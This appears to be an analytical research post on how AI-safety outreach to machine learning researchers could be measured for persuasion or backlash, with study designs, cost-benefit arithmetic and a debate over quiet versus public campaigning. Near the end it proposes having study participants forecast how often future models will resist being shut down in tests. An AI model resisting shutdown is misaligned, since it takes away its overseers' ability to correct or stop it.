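| Repeated surveys | Sceptics became more sceptical, or different people answered. Start a panel. | Some people became more worried, or worried newcomers arrived. Ask when and why people joined the field. | Opposite changes may have cancelled out. Change nothing. | Opinions moved closer, or sceptics stopped answering. Find the missing people first. |
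| Panel around an event | The event or that week's news hardened people. Pick the next date at random. | The event or the news convinced receptive people. Pick the next date at random. | A large, quick effect is unlikely if the panel was big enough. Carry on, and ask again after six months. | The event or the news narrowed the gap. Repeat the event on a random date. |
| Comparison of subfields or countries | Outreach probably hardened people, if earlier trends matched. Try a different kind. | Outreach probably convinced some people, if earlier trends matched. Find out whom it misses. | Fear of backlash is a weak reason for restraint. Look for evidence that outreach works. | Outreach probably narrowed the split. Extend it to a few new groups and measure again. |
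| Randomized texts | This text hardens some readers. Withdraw it. | This text works on receptive readers. Write another for sceptics. | Reading it in private does little. Try something else. | This text brings readers closer together. Use it more if the sceptics moved. |
| Randomized invitations | The invitation, the event or the gossip afterwards hardened people. Add a placebo event to find out which. | The event convinced mainly receptive people. Keep it for them. | The study was probably too small to tell. Check the margin of error. | The invitations narrowed the split. Invite more labs if the sceptics moved. |
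| Case histories | Outreach hardened these individuals. Test a version without whatever they objected to. | Outreach convinced these individuals. Compare them with people it left cold. | Other things mattered more to these individuals. Change nothing. | Outreach softened some opponents. Ask them what worked, then test it. |

Convergence is good news for the organisers only if sceptics became more concerned. Opinions could also converge because outreach put off researchers who were already worried, and an organiser who looked only at how much opinions varied would then expand a programme that was alienating its supporters.

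A workshop that convinces some people and puts nobody off may have done exactly what the organisers wanted, even if it widens the gap in opinion between researchers. That gap is a concern if it causes other problems, such as professors refusing to hire students who attended.

A result of "no detectable effect" means little without a margin of error. Before the study, organisers should decide how large a backlash would make them stop the outreach, and they should feel reassured only if the study rules out a backlash that large.

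### When results from different designs point different ways

If researchers who read about AI risk in private don't harden their views, but public events widen the spread of opinion, the argument alone is unlikely to be the cause, because both groups encountered it. The most likely causes are the speaker and the publicity. Organisers could test the two separately by having either a colleague or an outside advocate give the same talk, either in a closed room or recorded for the public, and comparing all four combinations.

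Until someone has done that, the result would favour talks by respected colleagues and papers at ordinary machine learning conferences, where a sceptic can judge the work without joining anything. Safety researchers often avoid those conferences. According to Transformer, Krueger says they give him several reasons: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are too busy. Language researchers have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. But publishing at even the fastest conferences takes about three months, which feels very long to people who think they have only a few years.

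Experts may also need a different kind of argument. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* summarizes public opinion research which found that trying to give people new beliefs works badly on those who know a subject well, and that changing what they emphasize works better. A talk to roboticists might therefore start with failures that already bother them. The research was about public opinion, so it is only suggestive for machine learning researchers.

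If the spread of opinion grows equally in heavily and lightly exposed subfields, fear of backlash is a weak reason to limit outreach. But this result wouldn't be evidence that outreach works, because outreach that changed nobody's mind would produce it too. The
 comparison also covers only the effect of additional workshops and talks. Both groups of subfields heard of the 2023 letters, so someone planning another worldwide letter would learn almost nothing from it.

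If only newcomers change their minds, as the Harvard talk hints, organisers should judge outreach to students separately from outreach to established researchers. For students, the useful measure may be what they work on two years later. For professors, it may be whether they supervise students working on AI safety and review those students' papers fairly. The two programmes still affect each other, because a student who wants to write a thesis on AI safety needs a supervisor. If a campaign convinces ten students but antagonizes the three professors who could have supervised them, fewer than ten are likely to become safety researchers.

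### How many persuaded researchers make up for one who hardens

Imagine that 1,000 researchers hear a talk on AI risk and 1,000 others hear a placebo talk. A month later, 160 people in the first group have become more concerned and 70 have hardened. In the placebo group, the numbers are 100 and 50. Net of the placebo group, 60 people became more concerned and 20 hardened. The talk gains on balance if

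> 60 × (value of one persuaded researcher) > 20 × (cost of one hardened researcher)

This holds unless hardening one researcher does more than three times as much harm as persuading one does good. The 20 is a net figure, so the number of people who hardened may be larger, but that doesn't affect the calculation as long as everyone counts the same.

Sampling error makes the estimate of 60 persuaded researchers uncertain by about 29 either way, and the estimate of 20 hardened researchers by about 21. The study could therefore establish a net gain only for someone who thinks hardening one researcher does at most about as much harm as persuading one does good. It couldn't establish a net loss, however much harm they think hardening does, because it can't rule out that the talk hardened nobody.

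Researchers also differ in how much influence they have. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* guesses that people in AI safety who fit the same flattering description could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. A factor of 100 would be enough to reverse the result. Say that a doctoral student counts as 1, and the head of a large lab, who decides what thirty people work on, counts as 100. If the talk persuades 60 students and hardens 19 students and one head of lab, the weighted total is 119 hardened to 60 persuaded. If the head of lab is among the 60 persuaded instead, the total is 159 persuaded to 20 hardened. A study of 2,000 researchers would include few heads of large labs, so chance could determine which side they ended up on.

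People may also not act on their new opinion, like the 13 researchers who told Gates that they might be interested in alignment research. If one in ten of the 60 persuaded researchers helps, and half of the 20 hardened ones do something obstructive, such as turning away a student, then 6 people help and 10 obstruct. The talk would then do more harm than good unless a helpful act does at least 1.7 times as much good as an obstructive one does harm.

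The analyst can report the break-even ratio and let readers compare it with their own. Organisers should write down their ratio before they see the results, because afterwards they could easily decide that the professors whose views hardened never mattered much. They should also recruit extra lab heads and well-known professors to the study, so that there are enough to report separately.

### What field-builders measure now

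Field-building organisations couldn't do this calculation today, because they mostly count the people they attracted and seem to have no figures for the people they put off.

The largest survey comes from the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, which gave away over $150 million in 2025. In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 60% of them, without being given a list, named a programme or organisation the team funded among the four main influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group. The writer, who works on the team, warns that the team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and that knowing who ran the survey may have influenced the answers.

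The survey was unlikely to detect a backlash because it looked for people who had joined the field or might join it. If a university group attracted 25 students and repelled 50, the survey could find the 25 but not the 50. The writer acknowledges that this kind of work can alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. She thinks her team's field has probably done much more good than harm, but this is a personal judgement about the whole field rather than a count.

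BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reports that 123 of the people who took its 2022 course, or 37%, later worked roughly full-time on AI safety. But 18 of them already did so when the course began, and BlueDot estimates that only 20, about 6% of the cohort, wouldn't be in the field without it. That estimate relies on what participants said about their plans and careers. Applicants who narrowly missed a place would be an obvious comparison group, but no programme of this kind seems to have published results for such a group.

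The evaluation most relevant to the dispute about machine learning researchers comes from Arkose, a non-profit that held one-to-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It found 179 of them by emailing authors from the main conferences. About half of the participants (52%) filled in a feedback form straight after the call, and 78% of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. If it accelerated none of the people who didn't respond, the share of all participants falls to 41%. Neither this form nor a short one that Arkose sent six months later could record the reactions of researchers who found the email irritating and deleted it.

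Arkose closed because it couldn't find funding. Funders gave it little or no explanation, so it could only guess that they might have feared putting off senior researchers. If so, they turned Arkose down partly because of a risk that nobody had measured and that Arkose was well placed to measure.

Public campaigns often report the size of their audience, but view counts don't measure whether viewers came away convinced, bored or furious. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a British non-profit, received just over 8,000 views across all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a video creator received 1.6 million.

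Surveys can also mislead by asking readers how a text changed their concern, because the question encourages them to say that it did. Wilson, who advocates mass outreach, asked this of 100 Americans after each had read one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% said they had become more concerned. He used no placebo and did not measure their concern beforehand. He also interprets an effect size of 0.228 as a moderate effect on concern. But it measures how much responses differed between the four texts, rather than the effect of reading any of them, and that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.179).

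An organisation could easily start counting the people its outreach puts off. Before emailing a list of researchers, it could randomly choose a fifth of them not to contact for six months. A university could then ask everyone on the list, including those who ignored the email, what they think of AI safety research and whether they would supervise a student in it.

### When a study is worth waiting for

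An organisation that plans to approach 10,000 researchers might estimate an 80% chance of a net gain equivalent to persuading 300 researchers, and a 20% chance of a net loss equivalent to losing 400.

> going ahead without a study: 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 400 = 160
>
> going ahead only if a perfect study is favourable: 0.8 × 300 = 240

A perfect study would therefore be worth up to 80 persuaded researchers. If waiting for it made the outreach a third less valuable, the 240 would fall to 160 and the benefit would disappear. Real studies are sometimes wrong, so they justify less delay. A study is worth nothing to organisers who would go ahead whatever it found.

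People who expect powerful AI soon will accept less delay. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter who expects AI to surpass top experts in 2028 thinks perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Another commenter points out that people often do useful work within a year of getting involved. Even so, someone with a two-year horizon can't do much with results that take 18 months to arrive.

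Results also go out of date. A study begun in spring 2026 of how researchers react to campaigners' warnings would still have been running when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July and when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September. By the end of the study, some researchers would have been hearing the same warnings from their employers. Studies of messengers and venues will probably stay useful longer than studies of particular claims about what AI can do.

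Experiments with short texts are the easiest to justify. Paying 2,000 researchers $50 each would cost $100,000, and the fieldwork would take a couple of months. One-to-one conversations are much harder to test. Arkose put its costs at around $1,000 per call, so 1,000 calls would cost about $1 million and, at Arkose's pace, take about five years.

Organisers can avoid most of the delay by studying outreach while they do it. If they approach the 10,000 researchers in random order, those still waiting are a comparison group for those already contacted. After contacting the first 2,000, organisers can look for signs of a large backlash and decide whether to continue.

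### Quiet persuasion, public campaigns, or neither

People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether to work quietly through experts or to build public pressure. Other people doubt that anyone should be persuading researchers at all.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues against a popular campaign. Few people know the arguments about AI risk well, so the most visible protests will shape what everyone else thinks of the field. Opponents will blame respectable organisations for the campaigners' mistakes, especially if the same donors fund both. He grants that radicals can help moderates, but only when the audience can tell them apart. He also doubts that a campaign could keep up with the technology, since a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. A road safety movement can use falling road deaths to decide when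 to change its demands, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht therefore expects more popular causes to take over the movement. He prefers narrow groups, such as youth organisations that campaign on child safety.

A case from 2025 illustrates his worry about association. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to run its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down AI labs the proper reaction to the race to build AI. Sherman later said he regretted the wording. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the episode but still argues for a public campaign.

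It argues that the quiet strategy has been tried for long enough. While safety advocates talked to one another and to officials, an industry-backed political group reported raising more than $75 million, and populist politicians took up the public's anger about AI. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, says that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. By September 2026, Fortune (2026) was treating remarks by Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz as evidence that extinction had become an acceptable subject in American politics.

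Supporters of public campaigns still have to explain how the coalition would hold together. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and researchers who write about superintelligence.

Leicht writes mainly about politicians and voters, so applying his argument to machine learning researchers requires evidence about researchers. Supporters of quiet persuasion should give up part of their case if letters published on randomly chosen dates leave researchers as willing as before to work with technical safety groups. Their case would be stronger if a letter demanding a shutdown also damaged the reputation of groups that hadn't signed it. But there would be little reason to favor quiet persuasion either if private conversations and technical talks changed nothing.

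Supporters of public campaigns could reasonably accept some hostility from researchers if the campaigns persuade voters and governments. Evidence of a backlash should change their minds if the researchers who became more hostile are the ones legislators ask for advice, or if an experiment shows that the campaign has little effect on voters. Audience figures can't establish either point. Akshyae Singh, who trains video creators to talk about AI safety, complains that people in the field rarely do anything without "absolute concrete proof". His complaint is fair if they demand proof only of new strategies, since nobody has proved that working quietly is effective.

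People who consider the risk unproven, such as Khlaaf, who demands disprovable claims, can't judge outreach by polarization alone, because outreach might unite the whole field around a mistake. They should care more about whether it improves researchers' judgement. An experimenter could test this by including a deliberately weak argument, like the AI Impacts decoy about music, and asking participants to forecast how often the next generation of models will resist being shut down in tests. If the weak argument persuades participants as well as the serious ones do, and their forecasts don't improve, outreach looks like salesmanship. If they reject the weak argument and forecast better than the placebo group, the sceptics should concede that participants learned something.

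Some people accept the risk but doubt that recruiting more researchers will reduce it. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thinks most current alignment research is useless, like most work in any field, and expects more from helping people understand what is at stake. Persuasion can also have unwanted results. According to Transformer, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. These doubters should reconsider if persuaded researchers go on to advise governments or refuse to train dangerous systems more often than similar people in a placebo group. Their case would be much stronger if most persuaded researchers took jobs building more powerful AI.
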